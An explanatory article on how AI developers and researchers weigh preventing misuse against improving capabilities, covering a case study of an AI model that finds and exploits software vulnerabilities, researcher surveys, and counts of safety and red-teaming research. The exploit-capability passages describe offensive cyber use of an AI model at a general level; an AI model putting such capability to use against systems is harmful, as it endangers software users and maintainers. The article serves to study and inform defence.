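# Anticipating misuse versus improving capabilities in AI research and development

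## What does it mean to weigh misuse against better performance?

In artificial intelligence (AI), anticipating misuse means working out how people might use a system to cause harm, and making that harder before they try. Most AI research and development aims instead to make systems do more, work better or cost less. Both kinds of work draw on the same researchers, computing power ("compute") and time before a release. They also conflict, because a more capable system can give more help to someone with bad intentions, and a measure that stops such people can make the system slower or less useful for everyone else.

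AI developers weigh misuse against better performance in ordinary decisions about which projects to start, how to divide compute and staff, when to release a system, and what to publish about it.

### Misuse, accident and structure

Misuse here means that a person or group uses an AI system to cause harm on purpose. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, used a broader definition that includes any unethical use, with malicious use as the clearest case. A fraudster who clones someone's voice to get money from that person's family misuses AI under either definition. In an accident, by contrast, a system behaves in a way that nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits someone.

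Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this pair left out a great deal, and they added structural harm, which can occur without malicious intent or a malfunction. It arises when a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. Their example is the European railways of 1914, which worked as their builders intended. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, which historians still dispute, this helped bring on the First World War and widen it.

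Categorizing a harm helps identify a remedy. Remedies for misuse target a malicious person's incentives or access, those for accidents target the engineer's care and competence, and those for structural harm target the rules and pressures that everyone faces. The boundaries between these categories are blurry. In the discussion under a forum post, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter places negligent but unintended harm somewhere between accident and misuse. For example, a company that sells a voice cloner without any check on consent has not misused it, but its carelessness is part of the cause when a fraudster does.

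### Capability, safety and dual use

Capability research aims to make AI systems do more, or work better or more cheaply. Safety research aims to make them less likely to cause harm, whether through misuse, accident or misaligned behaviour (a system acting against its developers' intentions). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes its focus as making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". Only part of safety research concerns misuse. Much of that part goes into safeguards that make misuse harder, such as trained refusals, filters, account checks and restricted access.

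A single piece of work can belong to both kinds of research. A better model often scores higher on safety tests because it is more capable overall, and *Safetywashing* (2024) warns against developers who present such gains as progress in safety. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposes counting work as a safety advance only if it improves safety relative to capability, which excludes methods that improve both equally.

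That test is hard to pass where a result or tool has dual use, meaning that it serves both beneficial and harmful ends.

### One coding agent, four decisions

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects software over many steps with little supervision. An agent that understands code well will also find flaws in it. Knowledge of these flaws helps maintainers repair them, but an attacker can also use it to write an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to break into a system.

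In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's tests. Testers put a program and its source code on an isolated system, asked the model in a short paragraph to find a vulnerability, and let it read the code, run the program and experiment. The model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a separate test on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview turned flaws into working exploits 181 times, whereas an earlier Anthropic model had done so twice in several hundred attempts.

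Mythos Preview's hacking skill came out of general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," Carlini and colleagues write. So the project choice that mattered for misuse was to build a better general-purpose model, which is a very ordinary capability project. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) had already described this difficulty in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*. Researchers cannot decide to build only beneficial capabilities, because a whole field's goal may be usable as a weapon once somebody reaches it.

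Some projects help defenders more than attackers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions TRACTOR, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA to translate software from C, a language prone to memory errors, into the safer language Rust. Such a translator would remove many flaws at once and be of little use to attackers.

The division of compute and staff determines how much the agent's skill helps the people who make repairs. Searching is cheap, with a thousand runs against OpenBSD costing under $20,000 in total and producing several dozen findings besides the old bug. Checking and repairing are slow. Anthropic hired security professionals to examine reports by hand before passing them on, to avoid swamping the maintainers, and at the time of the announcement maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws. Spending more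 compute on searching lengthens the queue of unpatched flaws, which takes more skilled people to shorten. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, although the skilled people those donations could support may well be scarcer than compute.

Spending also makes the results harder to interpret. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations and found that the May count was 262% above the 2025 baseline. It could not determine how much of the rise came from a better model and how much from a surge in spending on finding flaws.

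Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to a group of large companies and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, under the name Project Glasswing, so that they could start on repairs before similar models became widely available. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks (standard tests that yield a score), most of them tests of exploit writing, and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. If other developers keep to the trend, the defenders' head start is roughly that long. During the delay, maintainers outside the group also had flaws to find but could not use the model to find them.

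How much those maintainers missed is uncertain, because the model's gains were uneven. Epoch AI found a clear leap in exploiting flaws, but not in finding them. For the maintainers of curl, one of the most heavily audited code libraries, the model found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. But writing exploits also helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real and saves people from chasing false alarms.

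Researchers also have to decide what to publish. Carlini and colleagues withheld the details of unpatched flaws. For some of them they printed a cryptographic hash instead, a short string that reveals nothing about a document but lets anyone check later that it existed and has not changed. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, point out that even a published patch shows attackers how to find the bug, and they can then attack every machine whose owner has not yet installed the patch. With Mythos Preview, turning a disclosed flaw into a working exploit takes hours instead of weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

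There are many levels of disclosure between secrecy and full disclosure. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, arranges them on a scale from a bare idea through outline code and trained models to a ready-made product. The further along the scale a researcher goes, the less skill someone needs to misuse the work. Even sharing the bare idea carries some risk, which Ovadya and Whittlestone call an "attention hazard", because attackers learn from an announcement what is worth trying. Defenders also learn from it that they need to hurry, which is why Anthropic published at all.

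Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage eventually, based on the history of fuzzers, programs that feed software huge amounts of random input until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard part of defence. The comparison holds only if repairs keep up with discoveries, and the early figure of under 1% is not reassuring.

### Why improvement is easier to pursue

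A team that improves a coding agent can quickly measure its success by running a benchmark, then publish the score in a paper or launch announcement. A result like "from 2 exploits to 181" needs no explanation. The available benchmarks also cover some goals more than others. Of the roughly fifteen that Epoch AI collected, only one was explicitly about defence.

Work against misuse can't be scored the way performance can, because its outcome depends on what strangers decide to do. Ovadya and Whittlestone divide the path to harm into stages. Malicious people must learn that a capability exists and believe that it would help them. They need the skill and money to turn it into a working tool, and the tool must then benefit them enough that they keep using it. By 2019, Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expressions in a video in real time, had existed for three years, but no one had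 turned it into an easy-to-use product. The lack of misuse up to then showed little about how harmful it could be.

The same problem affects any safeguard that seems to work. If no attack comes, the safeguard may have stopped it, or nobody may have tried, or the attacker may have used a different tool. Safeguards are easier to assess in software security, where one can count the repaired flaws, but even there nobody can count the break-ins that the repairs prevented.

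Career and market incentives push in the same direction. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe the Uber self-driving car that killed a person in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the braking off. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. That was an accident, and the victim was in plain view on a road. Harm from misuse comes later and is caused by someone else, so the pull of visible progress would probably be even stronger.

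Economic incentives also affect how developers weigh misuse against performance. Bengio and colleagues, in the International AI Safety Report, observe that developers bear only part of the cost of the risks they create, and that the benefits of making society more resilient spread so widely that individual parties underinvest in it. But they also note that misuse erodes trust and slows adoption. A company that hopes to sell to banks and hospitals therefore has a commercial reason to prevent misuse.

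### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting for solid evidence of misuse would settle many disputes about how much effort prevention deserves, but by then misuse may be harder to control. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology and society, raised this objection, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes his argument that early in a technology's life, when people could still control it, they do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

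Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a similar process in machine learning as an "access ratchet", in which nobody can take back a capability once it is easy to use and has proved useful to malicious people. The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, cannot withdraw it once it is released. In their safety report, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while acting late may leave society exposed.

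Collingridge did not think the problem was hopeless. Genus and Stirling list his remedies, which include keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that tolerate error, and preferring decisions that can be corrected later. By that standard, giving a model to a limited group is better than publishing its weights, because the developer can still change course. Testing a finished model before release is also valuable, because the developer knows far more than when the project began, and withholding the model is still much easier than recalling it.

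The coding agent only partly fits the dilemma. The kind of harm was already known, since in 2019 Hagendorff listed the detection of software flaws among the easily misused applications of machine learning. But people could not predict when it would become practical. The UK government's AI Security Institute says that two years before it tested Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. A month before the announcement, Anthropic's researchers wrote that their current model was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

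### Early attempts to act

AI researchers and companies have tried several ways to act before harm is clear. In 2018 *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Miles Brundage and colleagues, forecast how criminals, states and others might use AI to cause harm. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and researchers argued over whether this was right. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began to require that papers include impact statements, which cover the work's possible effects on society, including harmful ones. Starting in 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and then other companies published frontier safety frameworks, policies that require safeguards or a halt when AI reaches dangerous levels of capability.

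## Do AI researchers worry about misuse, and do they act on the worry?

The people who made these early attempts already took misuse seriously. Surveys suggest that many other AI researchers also worry about it, though few have a particular misuse in mind. Interviews and studies of published papers suggest that the worry seldom changes how they work.

### What worries researchers most

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers in a large online repository. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analyse 4,260 of the responses in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, and they believe the survey is the largest of its kind. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered in their own words.

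The team sorted these answers by hand into 51 categories and gave some answers two or three labels. The most common category was malicious use (10.6%), which the team defines as intentional use for harm by members of the public or criminals. "Misuse" was second (9.9%), but here it means incorrect or inappropriate use, including carelessness and error. Misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%) followed. Fewer people named a fault in the technology itself. Performance, meaning errors and unreliability, accounted for 4.0%, and opacity, the difficulty of telling why a model gives a particular answer, accounted for 3.8%. Existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, accounted for 3.4%.

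These categories overlap. The team's example of misuse is an answer about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds malicious, and its example of misinformation is about fake videos that influence voters. So 10.6% probably understates how many people worry about deliberate harm. Adding the 9.9% would overstate it, because one answer can have both labels and some people were thinking only of carelessness. Nearly 25% of the answers mention malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

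Most of these worries were vague. Karanam, who read thousands of the answers as the project's main coder, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that respondents often mentioned misuse, but few described a specific case. It was unclear who would do what to whom, or even whether the harm would be intentional. A vague worry such as "bad actors" gives a researcher much less to work on than a specific one such as "fraudsters who clone a relative's voice". The survey format may explain part of the vagueness, since people tend to write short answers in a box for a single worry.

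The respondents were also optimistic, with 87% saying that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks and 9% saying that the risks are greater. In a separate survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%. Most of the researchers wanted advanced models to be open source, although the team did not define that term. This is in tension with a fear of criminal misuse, since nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. But openness is also a remedy for the concentration of power in a few companies, which 3.9% named as a worry, and the researchers who want open models may not be the ones who fear criminal misuse.

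The sample has clear limits. The official response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the analysis covers only the 4,260 people who finished it and gave consent, about 4% of those invited. The team offered no payment and wrote only in English, and people with strong views on AI's effects were probably more willing to reply. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, whereas companies build the most capable models. The answers also come from well before Claude Mythos Preview, and researchers' views of misuse may have changed since.

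### How the question changes the ranking

Even within the UCL sample, the ranking depends on the form of the question. When O'Donovan and colleagues offered a list of negative effects, the top three were disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. In the free answers, only 1.2% mentioned security risks and 0.9% fraud. Some people who ticked "cybercrime" may have written about malicious use in their free answers, and others may not have thought of crime until they saw it on the list.

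Other surveys vary more in their questions and respondents. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in one of six leading venues. In that survey, conducted in autumn 2023, about half the respondents rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves over the next thirty years.

Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists at US institutions in spring 2022, asking how likely they thought each of a list of possible harms and benefits was. O'Donovan and colleagues report that the largest group, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits. The UCL question about the balance of the two would not distinguish these people from those who expect little of either, because both can give the same answer.

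For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts on AI's risks, from many fields, in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasoning and then revise their answers.

| Survey | What respondents did | What came top | Where deliberate harm came |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Donovan and colleagues, open question | Named one worry in their own words | Malicious use (10.6%) | Top |
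| O'Donovan and colleagues, closed question | Chose negative effects from a list | Disinformation | Cybercrime in the top three |
| Grace and colleagues | Rated eleven scenarios | Spread of false information (86% saw substantial or extreme concern) | Dangerous groups making powerful tools, such as engineered viruses (73%) |
| Saeri and colleagues | Chose three of 24 risks | Weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) | Top |
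| Bao and colleagues | Rated the likelihood of five harms | AI giving some people too much power | No separate item |

The 73% and the 10.6% are compatible because they come from different kinds of question. For the 73%, respondents rated scenarios one at a time and could call all of them serious. More than 30% rated even the least worrying scenario as serious. For the 10.6%, respondents could name only one concern. Someone who fears engineered viruses, but fears mass unemployment slightly more, would count toward the 73% but not the 10.6%.

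Rankings also depend on how finely a questionnaire divides the harms. Saeri and colleagues put malware, biological weapons and autonomous weapons under one heading, and separate headings might each have attracted fewer votes. Grace and colleagues have no general item for misuse, but several of their scenarios involve it, including authoritarian rulers who use AI to control their populations (73%). Bao and colleagues' list of harms included inequality, lost jobs and threats to personal liberty, but did not mention criminals or terrorists. Terrorism appeared only among the benefits, as a threat AI might help fight, so researchers who feared that terrorists would use AI could not report that concern.

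Concern about a risk also doesn't have to match its expected severity. In the Delphi study, overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but twentieth by expected severity. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked high on both. On average, the experts gave them a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took further measures, and 12% if governments and organisations took cost-effective ones. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparably grave harm, so a costly cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues present the percentages as summaries of what experts believe, not as measured frequencies.

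Deliberate harm ranked at or near the top of respondents' concerns in every survey that gave them a clear way to name it. The surveys do not show whether concern has grown since 2023, because each team asked a different question of a different population.

### The dispute over forecasting surveys

Newspapers took much more interest in another part of Grace and colleagues' survey, which asked researchers for the probability that advanced AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for such numbers at all. They think this treats people who build a technology as if they had special knowledge of its future, and hides how uncertain and divided they are.

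Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports further objections. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many questions were written from the perspective of people who expect disaster. Some questions required respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face noted that the organisers had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Other critics pointed out that some of the survey's funding came from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in existential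 risk.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers many of these points in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her team's invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and they paid people to reply. Their response rate was 15%, compared with about 4% for the UCL survey by her count. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so the extinction questions can't have driven many away. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines produced the same median of 5%. She answers the broader complaint about guessing by arguing that every policy on AI already rests on a guess about the future, usually an unstated one.

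Grace's reply is convincing about who took part, but much less so about what the 5% median means. Her survey's results depend heavily on wording. Respondents' combined forecast gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the date was 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude between versions of a question, with far lower estimates from people who first saw the odds of some rare events. The 5% median is therefore weak evidence about the size of the risk, but decent evidence that most researchers do not dismiss it, which was Grace's other reason for asking.

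The 5% figure is also consistent with the UCL finding that few researchers name existential risk as their greatest worry. Someone can think there is a one-in-twenty chance of extinction and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. Neither team asked how likely any particular kind of misuse is. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents may have rated a scenario as concerning because it seemed probable, disastrous, or both.

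In Grace and colleagues' survey, 70% of researchers said that society should give safety research a higher priority than it does now. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports 68% in an earlier survey of machine-learning researchers, compared with 47% in 2016, although different definitions may explain some of the rise. But respondents can agree that society should do more without doing anything themselves.

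### What researchers do about it

In *"That's important, but..."* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American research universities, nine of them mainly in AI or related areas. They asked what the researchers did in their own projects about "unintended consequences", meaning effects on society that they did not intend, whether or not they could have foreseen them. The term includes misuse, such as a criminal's use of a published tool, but also biased classifiers and products that isolate their users.

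The interviewees generally thought such consequences important but did not regularly try to anticipate them in their research. Do and colleagues identify two main barriers: researchers had no formal method or guidelines for doing so, and academia rewards fast progress and frequent publication. Twenty people cannot represent computer science, but the direction of the finding is credible because people interviewed about ethics have reason to exaggerate their diligence, and these people admitted to doing little.

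In companies the distance between a result and its use is shorter. Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2025) interviewed 25 researchers at technology companies for *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, and also developed an assessment template with them. They found four factors that affect whether and how industry researchers deal with the harm their work might do:

- the researchers' relationship with product teams
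- organisational cultures that put innovation and speed first
- disagreements and misconceptions about what societal impact is
- a lack of adequate infrastructure for assessing it

Neither set of interviews separates misuse from other harms. In *Thorny Roses*, however, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, about dual use. They define dual use as the intentional, harmful reuse of technology and scientific artefacts, which is nearly the same as misuse. Most respondents were concerned that people might use their research this way but took only limited action, so the gap between worry and practice also appears when the question is about deliberate harm.

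Published papers show a similar pattern without relying on self-reports. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and recorded which qualities the papers presented as merits. Performance was among those merits in 96% of the papers. Only 15% explained how the project met a need in society, and 1% discussed its potential for harm.

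These papers came out in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, before NeurIPS required impact statements, when few readers would have expected a paper on faster optimisation to discuss harm. Papers also leave out much of what their authors considered, and a team that drops a dangerous project publishes nothing. The 1% figure therefore reflects publishing conventions as well as how concerned the researchers were. But young researchers learn what good work looks like from highly cited papers, and from these they would have learned to report performance and leave out misuse.

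### Incentives and training

Researchers most readily cite incentives as the explanation, and both sets of interviews support it. Deng and colleagues also describe a study by Rubambiza and others, which found that computing researchers may care a great deal about the social effects of their work but compromise to satisfy collaborators, funders and reviewers. On that account, their concern is sincere, but during the project they give it less weight than other people's approval.

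Companies face the same problem on a larger scale. Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer that slows down to restrict a dangerous capability puts itself at a competitive disadvantage. A researcher who asks an employer for a month to study misuse is asking it to accept that disadvantage.

The evidence on incentives warrants some caution because most of it comes from people explaining why they did not do something they call important, and "the system rewards speed" is a more comfortable answer than "I didn't think of it". Incentives also can't explain why the worries in the UCL survey were so vague, since respondents could have named a specific misuse in a free-text box in a few seconds.

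Lack of training explains the vagueness better. Deng and colleagues, summarising Do and colleagues' interviews, write that academic researchers often lack training and experience in this kind of thinking, and opportunities to work with experts from other backgrounds. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. That survey was about the risks of very advanced AI, so it is only indirectly relevant to misuse.

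University procedures do little to make researchers consider misuse. Ethics boards review the risks to people who take part in a study. They deliberately exclude the risks that the findings may pose to society, as the law often requires. A researcher can therefore pass every required ethics check for a voice cloner without anyone asking about fraud.

Still, teaching researchers more methods would probably not be enough. Do and colleagues list several existing ones, including Envisioning Cards, a deck of prompts that helps a design team think through a product's long-term effects on different people. Such tools suit teams that know roughly what their product is and who will use it, but a researcher developing a new training technique knows neither. Even a researcher with a suitable method needs time to apply it, so the problem of incentives remains.

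### Whose job is it?

Perhaps researchers don't act because they think responsibility lies with the people who use AI. The UCL answers give this some support, since many of them are about what happens after a system leaves the laboratory. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for the research and society for its uses.

But two thirds of the same respondents agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world effects. Bao and colleagues asked about a similar statement, that scientists are responsible for how other people use their discoveries. Their respondents' average answer was 2.8 on a five-point scale, slightly on the side of disagreement. They agreed more, at 3.7, that a discovery is neither good nor bad in itself and that only its use matters.

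The populations and dates differ, and so does who is blamed. A university researcher may take "people who create AI systems" to mean OpenAI or Google, whereas "scientists" and "their discoveries" refer to the researcher. Researchers can easily hold creators responsible while believing that they themselves only publish methods.

Some developers also feel unable to control what others do with their work. Do and colleagues mention an interview study in which contributors to open-source deepfake software felt this way because anyone may take and change the code. Contributors do lose that control once the code is public, but before then they can still decide what to release and how easy to make it to use. For most risks, including malicious use, the experts in the Delphi study agreed that developers of general-purpose AI bear a high or primary share of responsibility, together with governments,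 regulators and standards bodies, and that users bear at most a moderate share.

The gap may also not be a failing. A field can take misuse seriously without every member spending time on it, just as a hospital can control infections without every surgeon studying epidemiology. Working out how criminals might use a system takes knowledge of crime, and for biological weapons it takes knowledge of biology that most machine-learning researchers lack. Many papers also contribute one small part to systems that other people will assemble years later. Researchers working on better reasoning could hardly have predicted which software flaws Claude Mythos Preview would exploit, but testers could find out by trying the finished model.

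Grace and colleagues' survey suggests that many researchers also think another safety problem matters but that someone else should solve it. Of those who read a short argument about the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what people want, 54% called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Yet respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

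A division of labour between developing AI and assessing its harms works only if someone does the assessing and the two sides talk to each other. Deng and colleagues' findings cast doubt on whether this happens even inside companies, which have product teams to take over from researchers. The relationship with those teams is one of the four factors that shape whether researchers deal with harm, and the infrastructure for assessing harm is often missing. A university may have no product team. A researcher who puts working code online has already released it, and a specialist who examines it a year later can't take it back.

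The division-of-labour argument is much stronger for some researchers than for others. It largely excuses someone who proves a theorem about optimisation, and many of the papers that Birhane and colleagues read were about such general methods. It hardly excuses someone who publishes a ready-to-use voice cloner. Do and colleagues studied only researchers whose applied work had led, or could lead, to systems for the general public, and even they had no regular practice of thinking ahead about the consequences of their work. Pressure to publish and a lack of method explain this better than a reasonable division of labour does. For the rest of the field, the strength of the argument depends on how many people are working on misuse.

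## How much effort goes to preventing harm rather than improving systems?

No public record shows how many people work on preventing misuse. The closest substitutes are counts of research papers, which anyone can check, and figures on compute and spending, most of which come from AI companies. By both measures, safety research is a small share of AI research, and preventing misuse is only part of safety research.

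### Two counts of conference papers

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, examined the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. A language model assigned each paper to one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability, or general machine learning. On a second pass, it dropped papers in which safety was only a minor topic. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Most of the rise came after 2023, when the share was still 1.5%.

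*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) puts the 2025 share at about 12%, or more than 2,000 papers, up from about 9% in 2022. The two teams covered many of the same conferences, so the gap between 6.4% and 12% probably comes mostly from differences in what they counted.

Silva and Oduro based their definition of safety on AI companies' frontier safety frameworks and the field's research agendas. It covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They put most papers on bias and privacy in the ethics class, and papers on making ordinary models more dependable in the reliability class. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched titles and abstracts for words such as "harm", "threat" and "jailbreak", and for terms on topics such as fairness, toxic language and factual accuracy. A paper on why chatbots get facts wrong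 could therefore count as safety for them but not for Silva and Oduro. A keyword search also catches papers that mention a risk only in passing. Chalkidis and Søgaard could not check thousands of matches by hand, and they cared more about the trend than the exact numbers.

A third classification shows how much the count of safety papers depends on the definition of safety. Roytburg and Miller had earlier sorted papers from some of the same conferences, using a broad definition that included robustness and the measurement of uncertainty. Silva and Oduro looked up 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety research. Under Silva and Oduro's own scheme, only 27% counted as safety, 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and the rest as ethics.

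The 6.4% figure is also approximate. Silva and Oduro's least certain step was deciding whether safety was central to a paper. A second language model agreed with the first on 85% of papers, but much of that agreement could have been chance. Keeping the papers that the second pass dropped would raise the 2025 share to about 8%. The count also leaves out journals, workshops and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where a new test of harmful behaviour might well appear. Still, both teams found that safety's share is growing and that close to nine papers in ten are about other topics.

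### How much of the safety research concerns misuse

Silva and Oduro give no total for misuse, but their breakdown of 2,182 safety papers allows a rough estimate. The categories closest to misuse are red teaming (422 papers); adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to inputs designed to fool a model (127); safeguards (124); evaluations of dangerous capabilities (11); and biological risk (1). Together they total 685 papers, or 31% of the safety papers and about 1% of all papers the conferences accepted over the six years.

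That estimate could be too high, because some red-teaming papers are about faults unrelated to malicious users. It could also be too low, because the 398 papers on alignment training, which shapes a model's behaviour, presumably include some on teaching models to refuse harmful requests. A more generous figure for 2025 counts every paper in the three broad groups that contain all these categories. Those groups made up about 60% of that year's safety papers, or just under 4% of all accepted papers.

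Some work on deliberate harm also falls outside the safety class. Silva and Oduro's ethics class includes 187 papers on misinformation and public discourse and 27 on surveillance and policing. Only 8 of the safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Silva and Oduro object to the division between safety and ethics because they think the field treats a harm as a catastrophe or as mere bias depending on who is harmed. Their criticism also applies to counts of misuse, since research on election forgery and research on biological weapons may end up in different classes even though both concern deliberate harm.

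Chalkidis and Søgaard compared four established areas of safety research. Malicious use came third, well behind false information and discrimination. Their malicious use category mainly covers child sexual abuse material, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Most papers related to misuse are about models rather than the people who might misuse them. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, while about 1% study people and 0.8% draw on systems in use. A typical red-teaming paper can therefore report how often an attack gets a model to produce forbidden text. The dangerous-capability and biorisk categories, which have 12 papers between them, cover whether that text would help a criminal.

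Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest some reasons for this pattern, though they admit that these reasons rest heavily on their own perception. Researchers who need to publish prefer problems where they can expect progress, and toxic text is easy to label and detect. For some malicious uses, academics lack datasets and benchmarks. Secrecy probably matters too, since a team that studies how a model could help with a biological weapon has good reason not to present its results at a conference. One biorisk paper in six years therefore shows how little of this work an ordinary machine-learning researcher will come across, but it is a poor measure of how much governments and companies do.

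### What companies publish

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, used companies' own publications to estimate how much of their research is about safety. The sample was 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. A language model classified each item as safety or not from its title. The safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. The fall surprised Finke, because Anthropic has a reputation for putting safety first.

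Part of the fall may be an artefact of Finke's method. A reader commented on the forum copy of Finke's post that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate website, which Finke had not searched. Finke agreed that the analysis needed a second version. The original analysis also gives a short blog post the same weight as a year-long project.

Another commenter thought that counting publications could not answer the question, because companies publish little of their work on making language models more capable. DeepMind's work on scientific applications is safe to publish, so it makes safety look like a smaller share of the company's research, even though that work has little to do with DeepMind's main models. Finke had expected companies to publish successful capability results after a delay of perhaps six months, but the commenter replied that the leading companies rarely share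 such research at all.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supports the commenter. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

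If companies hide capability research and publish safety research, their publications overstate the share of effort that goes to safety. A rising share of safety publications may only mean that a company has become more secretive about its other research. Finke's trends are therefore weak evidence about how companies divide their effort.

### What companies disclose about compute and money

Compute is a better measure than publications because safety and capability research use the same chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) includes figures on how the company allocates compute. Safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

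This figure is unusually direct, but it covers only one company for one week. The economist Li Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the figure relies on best-effort labels. It also includes all safety research, with no separate figure for misuse. It presumably excludes filters that check customers' requests, since those run on the compute that serves customers.

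Gan cites a 2024 article in *Science* in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is far below that, but it is a share of compute rather than of budget. Much work against misuse needs many skilled people and few chips, so it takes up a larger share of salaries than of compute. For example, security professionals checked Claude Mythos Preview's bug reports by hand.

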